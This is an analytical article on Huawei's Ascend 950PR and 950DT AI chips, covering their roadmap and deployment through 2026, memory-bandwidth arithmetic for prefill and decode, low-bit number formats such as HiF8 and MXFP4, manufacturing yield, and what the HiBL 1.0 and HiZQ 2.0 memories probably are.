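# Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and their in-house high-bandwidth memory

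## What Huawei announced and why memory matters

The Ascend 950PR and Ascend 950DT are AI accelerators from the Chinese technology company Huawei, built for the arithmetic of training and running large neural networks. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the company, announced both in Shanghai on 18 September 2025, in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The two chips use the same compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, but differ in the memory packaged beside it. Xu promised the 950PR, with HiBL 1.0 memory, for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT, with HiZQ 2.0 memory, for the fourth. PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT for decode and training, which are the chips' intended uses.

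Xu described both memories, which are versions of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as proprietary. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have long dominated HBM production. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* called the promise of in-house memory "a pretty bold claim".

The two chips were the start of the first official plan that Huawei had published for the Ascend line. An Ascend 960 with twice the computing power, memory capacity and memory bandwidth was due in the fourth quarter of 2027, and an Ascend 970 a year later. Xu acknowledged that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, and he based the plan on that. To compensate, Huawei joins many weaker chips into what it calls a SuperPoD, a group of machines that works as one computer. The largest version of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, also due in the fourth quarter of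 2026, was to hold 8,192 Ascend 950DTs.

### How an accelerator depends on its memory

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce output, the chip must fetch those weights from memory and multiply them with the numbers that represent the text. Its speed therefore depends on how many operations it can do each second and on its memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes it can move to or from memory each second.

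Ordinary computer memory, DRAM, usually sits on a circuit board some distance from the processor and connects to it through a fairly small number of wires. To make HBM, the manufacturer thins DRAM dies, etches vertical holes through them, fills the holes with metal, and bonds eight, twelve or more dies into a stack. The stack goes into the same package as the compute die, usually on a slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects the two. Up to the HBM3E generation, the industry standard gives each stack 1,024 data wires. At 8 gigabits a second per wire, a stack delivers 1,024 gigabytes a second, or about 1 TB/s, and an accelerator usually has several stacks.

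Stacking also makes HBM hard to produce. One bad die or bond can spoil the whole stack, so a company that makes good DRAM can still struggle to make HBM in quantity. If each layer is added successfully 99% of the time, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks will have no defects; at 95% per layer, only 54% will.

How much memory bandwidth a chip needs depends on which stage of the work it is doing. Xu said the 950DT has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and can perform 1 PFLOPS, or a thousand trillion operations a second, on 8-bit numbers. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. At those rates, the chip would take 25 milliseconds to read all the weights once. Each token (a word or piece of a word) requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 200 billion operations in total, which would take 0.2 milliseconds.

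Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, so the arithmetic takes 2 seconds while the fetching still takes about 25 milliseconds. A chip with half the memory bandwidth would finish at nearly the same time.

During decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, the chip spends more time reading memory than calculating. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. With a single user, it calculates for 0.2 milliseconds out of every 25 and spends the rest waiting for memory. Faster arithmetic would not raise its limit of 40 tokens a second, but doubling the memory bandwidth would double it.

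Operators soften the problem by serving many users together, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. On the figures above, the arithmetic catches up with the fetching at 125 users. But every user's conversation also has its own cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and the chip must read that cache again for each new token. Serving users together does not spread this cost, and it grows with the length of the text. (Real chips fall short of both rated speeds, and the sums leave out some of the work, but the gap between the two stages is wide enough to survive that.)

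This is why Huawei has two products. An operator can process the prompt on a 950PR, which has cheaper, slower memory, and pass the resulting cache to a 950DT, which has the fast memory that decode needs. Xu grouped recommendation systems, which choose what a shopper or viewer sees next, with prefill, as work that needs a lot of computing but less bandwidth. These systems also rely on enormous lookup tables, and Xu's solution was to keep the tables in a large memory pool that many processors share, so that each accelerator needs less memory of its own. Xu grouped training with decode because it needs high bandwidth both to memory and between chips.

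### The foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

Xu justified the two memories by their cost and their suitability for different workloads. He said HiBL 1.0 would be more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E, and that customers would spend less on hardware for work that does not need the fastest memory. Export controls gave Huawei a more pressing reason to develop its own memory, but Xu did not mention them when he introduced the chips.

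The previous accelerator, the Ascend 910C, relied on foreign chips for computing and memory. Two weeks after the keynote, Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported on a teardown by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to identify their makers. TechInsights found compute dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and older-generation HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had reportedly obtained the TSMC dies through a shell company, despite US export controls. TSMC replied that the die matched one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since halted production and sales of those chips.

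The teardown examined only a sample of 910Cs, so it cannot establish what share of all 910Cs cont

ains foreign dies. Huawei also has the compute die made domestically by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, although Notebookcheck noted that SMIC still had trouble producing enough working dies.

Huawei's position on HBM was worse. In December 2024 the US government extended its export controls to HBM, which cut off sales to China, including those by Korean makers. Chinese buyers had stocked up in the quarter before the controls took effect. By October 2025, according to Notebookcheck, that stock was running out quickly, and Chinese buyers were reportedly adding to it by desoldering HBM from products that had been packaged loosely for this purpose. Notebookcheck expected memory to be the main limit on 910C production from then on.

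Huawei's own memory would lift that limit only if its parts came from inside China. The word "proprietary" does not establish this, because a company can design a memory and own the rights to it while buying the DRAM dies from another company. Xu did not name a manufacturer for either HiBL 1.0 or HiZQ 2.0 when presenting them.

### Promised dates and events up to December 2026

Huawei released the 950PR in the quarter it had promised, putting the Atlas 350, a plug-in card built on the chip, on sale on 20 March 2026. By early June, the V4 model from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was running on the Ascend 950 platform, as TrendForce reported in *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

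In the same report, Chen Lin, who heads Huawei Cloud's business in China, said the company planned to put the 950DT on its cloud in August, ahead of the fourth-quarter date. In July Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) describes a machine with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum given in the keynote.

Zhou Yuefeng, the chief executive of Huawei Cloud, gave firm dates for the cloud service in September at Huawei Connect 2026, the company's annual conference. He said customers in China could rent 1,024-card Ascend 950 clusters from 30 September and customers elsewhere from 30 November (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026).

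Huawei met both dates, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, but these are design targets, not yet results from customer use. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), drawing on The Register, also reported that worldwide rental had begun, with particularly strong demand in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates. Neither outlet named a customer.

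TechNode also did not specify which of the two chips the rented clusters contain. It is probably the 950DT, because the clusters have the same 1,024 cards and 256 TB of memory as the SuperPoD from July, which Xu had said Huawei would build with 950DTs. If so, paying customers could use the 950DT one day before the start of the quarter that Xu had promised, and about a month after Chen's earlier date.

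Two data centres provide more direct evidence. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that a 950DT cluster had started work in mid-November in Shantou, a port city in southern China. It cost 1 billion yuan, about $150 million, and stands where China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore. The cluster processes data sent by foreign customers and returns only the output, so Huawei can sell the use of its chips abroad without shipping them. ServerNews called this the first cluster built on the 950DT, but it is better described as the first for foreign customers. The same article mentions another 950DT cluster, with room for up to 1,024 accelerators, that Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch had started in September.

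At the September conference, Huawei also moved up the launch of the 950DT's successor, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027 and scheduled a 960PR for the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). The 2025 roadmap had listed a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027.

The 950DT is therefore in commercial use, roughly on schedule. Whether Huawei is shipping it in volume is much less certain. At the September conference, Huawei counted more than 1,000 supernodes (another name for SuperPoDs) with the older Ascend 910C, up from the just over 300 Xu had counted a year earlier, as TechNode reported in *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). TechNode reported no such figure for the Ascend 950 supernodes, only that they had entered commercial use.

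The best indication of scale comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg in September, whose account appears in a Ukrainian version of the report, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026). According to them, DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, the number in about 156 clusters the size of the one in Shanghai. It plans to run its models on the chips and, according to one person, has no current plan to train on them, although Huawei markets the 950DT for both. One person said that shortages of components such as advanced memory would limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands in 2026. That figure is a forecast of what Huawei could make, given with almost four months of the year left, not a count of chips delivered. Huawei also has other customers, and DeepSeek may wait more than a year for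 its full order.

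## The compute die shared by both chips

Huawei's white paper *昇腾 950 NPU 架构白皮书* ("Ascend 950 NPU architecture white paper") describes two AI dies in each package, which do the arithmetic, and two I/O dies, which handle connections to other chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes a purported image of the 950PR that fits this layout, with two compute dies in the centre and what appear to be I/O dies beside them. In the keynote, Xu spoke of a single "Ascend 950 Die", probably meaning one die design, of which every 950PR and 950DT carries two copies.

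The two AI dies together have up to 36 subsystems, or 18 each if Huawei splits them evenly. Each subsystem has one matrix core and two vector cores. The matrix core multiplies grids of numbers, which is most of the work in a neural network, and the vector cores do the remaining arithmetic, such as rescaling results between layers. The dies also share 128 MB of cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The hardware keeps the cached data consistent across both dies, so software can treat the pair as one processor.

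### SIMT and smaller memory accesses

The vector cores of earlier Ascend chips ran only SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) code, in which one instruction performs the same operation on many neighbouring numbers. On the 950, one such instruction can process 256 bytes, or 128 16-bit numbers. SIMD needs little silicon and works well when the data lie in order, but badly when they are scattered. For example, a recommendation system may need row 17 of a lookup table for one shopper and row 90,412 for the next, and a SIMD program has to gather those rows before it can process them together.

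The 950 adds SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes instructions for one small task, called a thread, and the hardware runs many copies of it, each with its own memory addresses. According to Huawei's programming guide, *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, each vector core has four schedulers and can run up to 2,048 threads. The threads share 128 KB of registers, the core's fastest storage, so each thread gets 127 registers if the program has up to 256 threads, but only 16 if it has 2,048.

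*CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to write low-level Ascend code, recommends SIMD for regular access patterns and SIMT where the data determine which addresses a program reads or which branch it takes. Nvidia built CUDA, its programming system, on the SIMT model. Epoch AI therefore sees SIMT support as an attempt to make Ascend easier to program, and notes that Huawei gave it die area even while shrinking the dies.

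Huawei also reduced the chip's smallest memory access from 512 bytes to 128. If a program needs a 128-byte row from a table, a chip that fetches 512 bytes wastes three-quarters of its memory bandwidth on unneeded data. The change helps most with the scattered lookups in recommendation systems. It does little for reading a model's weights, which are usually stored in long contiguous blocks.

### The number formats, bit by bit

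A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits and mantissa bits. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa places the number between that power and the next. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, with 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and BF16, with 8 and 7.

FP8 has two common layouts. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448. Developers typically use it for weights and for activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits, and its largest value is 57,344. Gradients, which a training program uses to adjust the weights, vary much more in size, so E5M2 suits them.

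MXFP8 also uses 8-bit numbers, but groups them into blocks of 32. The numbers in each block share an 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies each of them. The scale adds a quarter of a bit per number, for a total of 8.25 bits.

MXFP4 has the same block size and the same kind of scale, but each number has only a sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. Before scaling, the possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The format's main weakness is that the scale has to suit the largest number in the block, so if one number is a hundred times larger than the rest, the rest all round to zero.

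HiF8, Huawei's own format, has no block scale. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a layout that changes with the size of the number. A "dot field" of 2 to 4 bits after the sign bit determines how the remaining bits divide between exponent and mantissa.

| Dot field | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Exponents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
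| 001 | 1 | 3 | −1 and 1 |
| 01 | 2 | 3 | ±2 and ±3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | ±4 to ±7 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 | ±8 to ±15 |
| 0000 | 0 | 3, read as an exponent | −22 to −16 |

The number 5, for example, is 1.25 × 2². Its sign bit is 0 and its dot field is 01. The exponent 2 is 10 in binary. HiF8 stores a 0 for the exponent's positive sign and omits the leading 1, which is always there, so the exponent field is 00. The mantissa for 0.25 is 010. The full code is 0 01 00 010.

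HiF8 is therefore as precise as E4M3 for numbers near 1 and less precise for very large and very small ones. It would round 300 to 256, where E4M3 would round it to 288, but it can represent numbers up to 32,768. Counting the smallest values, it spans 38 powers of two, against 40 for FP16. Xu said HiF8's precision was close to that of FP16. Its range is close, but FP16 has 10 mantissa bits and HiF8 has at most 3, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to the accuracy of the models that use the format.

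Fewer bits also mean less memory. For a model with 70 billion weights, the totals are:

| Format | Bits per weight, with scales | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 or BF16 | 16 | 140 GB |
| FP8 or HiF8 | 8 | 70 GB |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 72.2 GB |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 37.2 GB |

The MXFP4 scales take up 2.2 GB of the 37.2 GB. At 16 bits, the weights would nearly fill the 144 GB that Xu announced for the 950DT, leaving almost no room for users' caches. Decode is also faster in MXFP4, because one pass through the weights at 4 TB/s takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 35 at 16 bits. These savings may matter as much as the extra arithmetic to a company short of fast memory.

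### How accurate the formats are

Huawei employees wrote the main published tests of these formats on Ascend. Luo and colleagues had no chip that could compute in HiF8, so they simulated it by rounding the inputs of each matrix multiplication to values that HiF8 can represent. They trained 21 image, translation and other conventional networks this way, and the scores differed from those of FP16 training by −0.31 to +0.37 points. One small object-detection network at first lost 1.67 points and recovered only when they changed the rounding method for gradients.

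They also trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model reached 12.54 in HiF8 and 12.62 in FP16, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model reached 7.53 in HiF8 and 7.40 in FP16. The differences are small, but the runs were short, at most 21.3 billion tokens each, and the 13-billion-parameter models used an extra scale for each tensor, or array of numbers.

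Converting a finished model to HiF8 is riskier. For the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, perplexity rose only from 3.13 to 3.16. For the similarly sized OPT-66B, it rose from 7.74 to 106.9, which makes the model useless. SmoothQuant, a method that reduces the effect of unusually large activations, brought it down to 7.92.

*Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why HiF8 can work less well for running finished models than for training them. Most weights in Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, have magnitudes between 2⁻⁹ and 2⁻⁵, where HiF8 has only one or two mantissa bits, while many of the format's codes represent magnitudes that rarely occur. Multiplying the weights by a suitable factor first moves them into the range where HiF8 is more precise, and it then preserves them about as well as MXFP8 does.

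Zhao and colleagues then converted the weights and activations of two models to HiF8, MXFP8 and MXFP4, and compared their average benchmark scores with those in BF16. With simple rounding, Qwen3-8B lost 0.3% of its score in HiF8, nothing in MXFP8 and 10.2% in MXFP4. Huawei's openPangu-7B lost 2.2%, 1.4% and 8.6%, respectively. The best correction method for each model reduced the MXFP4 losses to 6.5% for Qwen3-8B and 6.2% for openPangu-7B. When the researchers also stored openPangu-7B's cache in MXFP4, the model lost more than 60% of its score.

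Training in 4 bits is harder still, because gradients contain more extreme values. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained three models, ranging from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens each. With MXFP4, the final loss (the model's prediction error) was 1.4% to 1.8% higher than with BF16. Even this result required three techniques: random rounding of gradients, a transformation that spreads out extreme values, and a scaling rule that avoids cutting off the largest numbers. These steps run in higher precision, which uses up some of the time that 4-bit arithmetic saves.

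The same team got better results from HiF4, Huawei's own 4-bit format, which groups 64 numbers under three levels of scales and takes 4.5 bits per number. With one remedy, its loss was 0.85% to 1.25% above BF16. With no remedy, its loss on the smallest model was 1.55% above BF16, compared with 1.79% for MXFP4 with all three remedies. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, HiF4 also cut the losses from converting finished models by roughly half or more. But Xu promised HiF4 for the Ascend 960, so buyers of the 950 have to use MXFP4 if they want 4-bit arithmetic.

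Huawei's documents are also inconsistent about how far the 950 supports MXFP4. Taghian and colleagues wrote that no Ascend chip yet ran it natively, and they simulated it on the older 910B3. Huawei's programming guide doesn't list it among the matrix core's formats. Yet Huawei gives MXFP4 ratings for products already on sale. The paper and the guide may be out of date, but none of these sources shows how fast a real model runs in MXFP4 on a 950. Even with hardware support, a model may not train well in the format, so developers still have to find effective remedies and check that they keep working over runs much longer than 50 billion tokens.

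### Rated compute and the three bins

Xu announced 1 PFLOPS in FP8, MXFP8 and HiF8, and 2 PFLOPS in MXFP4, for the whole series. Huawei's later product data divide the series into bins, which are versions with different numbers of working cores. The ratings below are in TFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS equal 1 PFLOPS).

| Matrix cores | Sold as | MXFP4 | FP8, MXFP8, HiF8 | FP16, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 950DT | 2,007 | 1,034 | 547 |
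| 32 | 950DT, 950PR | 1,784 | 919 | 486 |
| 28 | 950DT, 950PR | 1,561 | 804 | 425 |

Only the 36-core bin meets the keynote figures, and Huawei lists it only for the 950DT. The 950PR's MXFP4 performance is 11% or 22% below the keynote figure, depending on the bin. The Atlas 350 card uses the smallest bin. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reported 1.56 PFLOPS for the card at its launch, which matches the table.

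These ratings combine the matrix and vector cores, which is why MXFP4 is not quite twice as fast as FP8. The matrix cores run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, and four times as fast in MXFP4. The figures for the 36-core bin fit if the vector cores contribute about 61 TFLOPS in every format, which leaves about 973 for the matrix cores in FP8. According to the programming guide, each matrix core can multiply two 16×16 matrices per cycle in FP16, which takes 8,192 operations. The matrix cores' share of the ratings then implies a clock speed of about 1.65 GHz for all three bins, so they appear to differ only in the number of cores.

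The Atlas 950 SuperPoD also uses chips from below the top bin. Huawei rates one of its cabinets, which holds 64 950DTs, at 114.1 PFLOPS in MXFP4, or 1.78 PFLOPS per chip. That matches the rating of the 32-core bin, as do the cabinet's FP8 and FP16 ratings. Each chip's bandwidth to other chips is also lower than announced, at 1.68 TB/s instead of 2 TB/s. The chip's 18 ports together carry 2,016 GB/s, counting both directions, and 15 of them would carry exactly 1,680 GB/s. Huawei may therefore have left three ports out of this network, though it gives no reason for the lower figure.

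Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, has about twice the rated compute of the best 950. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 989 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. The 36-core bin reaches 55% of the H100's FP16 figure and 52% of its FP8 figure, while the 28-core bin reaches 43% and 41%. The H100 does not support 4-bit arithmetic. In MXFP4, the top 950DT does about as many operations per second as an H100 does in FP8, but with a greater loss of accuracy.

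At 4-bit precision, the newer B300 is the fairer comparison. Epoch AI rates it at 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.7 times the top 950DT and 8.6 times the chip in the Atlas 350. These figures are all theoretical peaks. Epoch AI expects the gap to be wider in practice because Nvidia's more mature software uses more of the hardware's capacity.

### Who makes the die, and why it shrank

When Huawei presented the 950, it did not disclose the compute die's manufacturer, process or size. SMIC is the likely manufacturer because Huawei has no access to TSMC's leading processes, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* noted. According to Epoch AI, the 950 uses N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production.

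The physical evidence for N+3 comes from Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. TechInsights took the chip apart and confirmed that SMIC had made it on N+3 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). It called the process a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. SMIC makes N+3 chips without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which TSMC uses for its finest features, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error.

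SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later examined the same processor and found that its closest wires were 32.5 nm apart from centre to centre, according to Tom's Hardware. That is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop chips, but N+3 still packed in 38% fewer transistors per unit of area than Intel's process can. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its next generation, Rubin.

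These teardowns show that SMIC can make N+3 chips in volume, but not that the Ascend 950 is one of them. No teardown of the 950 appears to have come out by early December 2026, so its process and die area are still estimates.

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 910C has two compute dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Tom's Hardware reported a measurement of 665.61 mm² for the compute die of the related Ascend 910B, which supports the 910C figure. If the 950 estimate is right, the chip has about 40% less compute silicon than the 910C.

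It also appears to be slower than the 910C in 16-bit formats. Xu gave 300 PFLOPS for a SuperPoD of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or about 780 TFLOPS per chip. This is presumably a 16-bit figure, since the 910C has no native FP8. The best 950 reaches 547 TFLOPS. Huawei's advance in rated compute therefore depends on customers moving to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

The probable reason for the smaller dies is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the chance that a die has none is

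yield = exp(−defect density × area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with an older 137 mm² Kirin phone chip, for which it assumes a 70% yield. That implies about one defect per 384 mm². At the same density, 35% of 400 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with 18% of 665 mm² dies and 12% of 800 mm² dies.

A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 177 dies of 400 mm², of which 62 would be perfect, enough for 31 chips. It has room for 106 of the larger dies, of which 19 would be perfect, enough for 9 chips. Even allowing for the 950's lower 16-bit speed, Huawei would get more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of the smaller dies.

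The 70% is an assumption, and the formula counts only perfect dies. Huawei can also use imperfect dies by switching off the damaged cores and selling the chip as a lower grade. A 32-core chip needs 16 of the 18 cores on each die to work, if the two dies share them equally. If every defect hit a core and disabled only that core, about 91% of the 400 mm² dies would qualify. Some defects will hit shared circuits and ruin the die, so on these assumptions the usable share is between 35% and 91%. This could explain why Huawei fills its flagship cabinets with 32-core chips.

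TechInsights was much more pessimistic, arguing in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 would not be viable for such chips because the process was new and dies much larger than a phone chip's would have low yields. Huawei put the Atlas 350 on sale that same month, so it had a source of working dies. But sales alone do not show what share of dies work, and without access to TSMC, Huawei may accept yields that would be uneconomic for Nvidia.

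## The two memories, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0

In the keynote, Xu gave figures only for the faster memory, HiZQ 2.0, which he promised would provide 144 GB at 4 TB/s in the 950DT. Epoch AI lists the 950PR, which uses HiBL 1.0, at 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s. Huawei's white paper gives the same figures for that chip's larger bin.

Xu also said that all the new chips would have more memory than their predecessors and twice the bandwidth, but the 950s fall short of that. The 910C has 128 GB of memory at 3.2 TB/s. The 950PR has the same capacity but half the bandwidth, and the 950DT has only 25% more bandwidth than the 910C.

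The products that Huawei has since listed carry less memory than the full versions of the chips:

| Version | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, 32 cores | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950PR in the Atlas 350 card, 28 cores | HiBL 1.0 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| 950DT as announced | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 950 cabinet | HiZQ 2.0 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |

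Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 lists 96 GB of memory for each of the 64 chips in a cabinet. Xu had promised 1,152 TB for 8,192 chips, or 144 GB each. Huawei's white paper lists the 950DT with either amount, but the flagship Atlas 950 uses the 96 GB version. The 950DT is meant for work that needs a lot of memory, yet in that machine it has less than the cheaper 950PR.

The accelerators in a 1,024-chip SuperPoD have 96 GB of memory each, or 96 TB in total, so the 256 TB that Huawei advertises doesn't mean 256 GB per chip. Most of the other 160 TB must be ordinary DDR5 memory attached to the machine's CPUs. Each of the 16 cabinets has room for 12 TB of DDR5.

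### What the bandwidth allows

A chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth is the number of operations it must do on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy. At the announced 1 PFLOPS in FP8, that is 625 operations per byte for the 950PR and 250 for the 950DT. The figures are slightly lower at the ratings of the actual bins, about 574 for both versions of the 950PR and 230 for the 950DT in the cabinet.

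With two operations per token for each one-byte weight, the 950PR has to use every weight it fetches for about 313 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with 125 for the 950DT. A prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to reach that point, so slow memory has almost no effect on the 950PR's prefill speed. In decode with a single user, the chip would use only 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

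Nvidia's H100, with 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, can perform about 590 operations for each byte it moves, close to the 950PR's ratio. The 950DT can move more than twice as many bytes per operation as the H100. On paper, the 950DT therefore trails Nvidia's chips more in computing than in memory speed.

A 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 takes up 70 GB, so a single user can get at most about 23 tokens a second from the full 950PR (1,600 ÷ 70) and 57 from the 950DT (4,000 ÷ 70).

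How far batching, or serving many users together, raises the total depends on capacity as well as bandwidth, since every user's cache has to fit in memory. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache holds 163,840 numbers per token. At one byte each, a 10,000-token conversation takes up 1.64 GB. If one chip holds the whole model and fills its remaining memory with such conversations, the ceilings are:

| Version | Users that fit | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
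|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, 112 GB | 25 | 13 | 315 |
| 950PR, 128 GB | 35 | 13 | 440 |
| 950DT, 96 GB | 15 | 42 | 630 |
| 950DT, 144 GB | 45 | 28 | 1,250 |

The two versions of the 950DT have the same bandwidth, but the larger one produces twice as much in total because it can hold three times as many users. Each user gets slower service, as the chip has more caches to read for every token. In all four cases memory remains the limit, with the arithmetic taking less than a fifth of the time. (Operators usually split a model across several chips, which leaves more room for caches on each and narrows the gap between the two versions.)

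### What HiBL 1.0 is

Huawei calls HiBL 1.0 a low-cost HBM and also lists it as HBM in the Atlas 350's specification. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of DRAM mass-produced for phones and other devices.

The low bandwidth is one reason. The 910C gets twice as much bandwidth from the same 128 GB, using mostly HBM2E, an HBM generation that was already old when Huawei announced the 950. It would be strange for a new HBM to do so much worse. Other kinds of memory can also reach 1.6 TB/s. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 does so with GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards.

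LPDDR could also reach 1.6 TB/s. At 8.5 gigabits a second per wire, a common top speed for the LPDDR5X generation, the chip would need about 1,500 data wires, compared with 64 in a typical phone. But four HBM stacks running at only 3.1 gigabits a second per wire would deliver the same bandwidth. The bandwidth figure therefore makes standard HBM less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The purported image of the 950PR package is better evidence, if genuine. It shows large modules, apparently memory, above and below the compute dies. Epoch AI judges that they sit too far from the compute dies for HBM's fine wiring. LPDDR uses fewer, faster wires that can run farther.

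Epoch AI also cites supply. When the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, produced too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips but was already making LPDDR in quantity. This fits well with the view that the memory is LPDDR, but it assumes that Huawei buys it from CXMT, which Huawei has not said.

The smaller version of the 950PR has exactly seven-eighths of the larger one's cores, memory capacity and bandwidth. Huawei may therefore have divided the memory into eight equal parts of 16 GB and 200 GB/s, and disabled one in the smaller version. Eight LPDDR modules would suit that arrangement better than four HBM stacks, because Huawei would have to disable half of one HBM stack. That is possible, though, because HBM is divided into independent channels.

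Epoch AI does not rule out a third possibility, that the memory is a custom or hybrid DRAM that CXMT designed for Huawei. Memory makers follow industry standards so that many customers can use their parts, which matters less when there is one supplier and one customer. Such a memory might have short stacks or an unusually wide interface, which would give Huawei some justification for calling it HBM.

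HiBL 1.0 seems more likely to be LPDDR-like memory, possibly a custom variant, but much of the case rests on a single unverified image. A cross-section of one module would show how many DRAM dies it holds and how they connect to the compute die. If HiBL 1.0 is close to LPDDR, Huawei can make the 950PR without the difficult stacking that keeps HBM scarce. The 950PR would then not be evidence that Huawei has a source of domestic HBM, and that claim would rest on HiZQ 2.0 alone.

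### What HiZQ 2.0 is

HiZQ 2.0 is much more clearly HBM, since 4 TB/s would be very hard to reach any other way. What generation it belongs to depends on how many stacks the 950DT carries, which Huawei's keynote and product page do not give. Epoch AI assumes four. With the standard 1,024 data wires per stack, the possibilities are:

| Stacks | Capacity per stack, 96 GB and 144 GB versions | Bandwidth per stack | Speed per wire |
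|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 GB and 36 GB | 1,000 GB/s | 7.8 Gb/s |
| 6 | 16 GB and 24 GB | 667 GB/s | 5.2 Gb/s |
| 8 | 12 GB and 18 GB | 500 GB/s | 3.9 Gb/s |

The HBM3 standard runs at up to 6.4 gigabits a second per wire, or 819 GB/s per stack. Four such stacks would deliver 3.3 TB/s, well below Huawei's figure. HBM3E stacks reach about 1.2 TB/s each, so if HiZQ 2.0 uses four stacks, it would have to be a slower form of HBM3E or something equivalent. The capacities also fit HBM3E, whose stacks usually hold 24 GB or 36 GB, in eight or twelve layers of 3 GB each.

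Six stacks would make HiZQ 2.0 less impressive, because each could be ordinary HBM3 running below its top speed. HBM3 stacks are usually 16 GB or 24 GB. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the leading products, which now means HBM3 against HBM4. So if the 950DT has four stacks, either Chinese manufacturers are ahead of that estimate, or the DRAM is foreign, or Huawei uses a non-standard interface with more wires. Even without a teardown, a clear photograph of the package would help establish the number of stacks.

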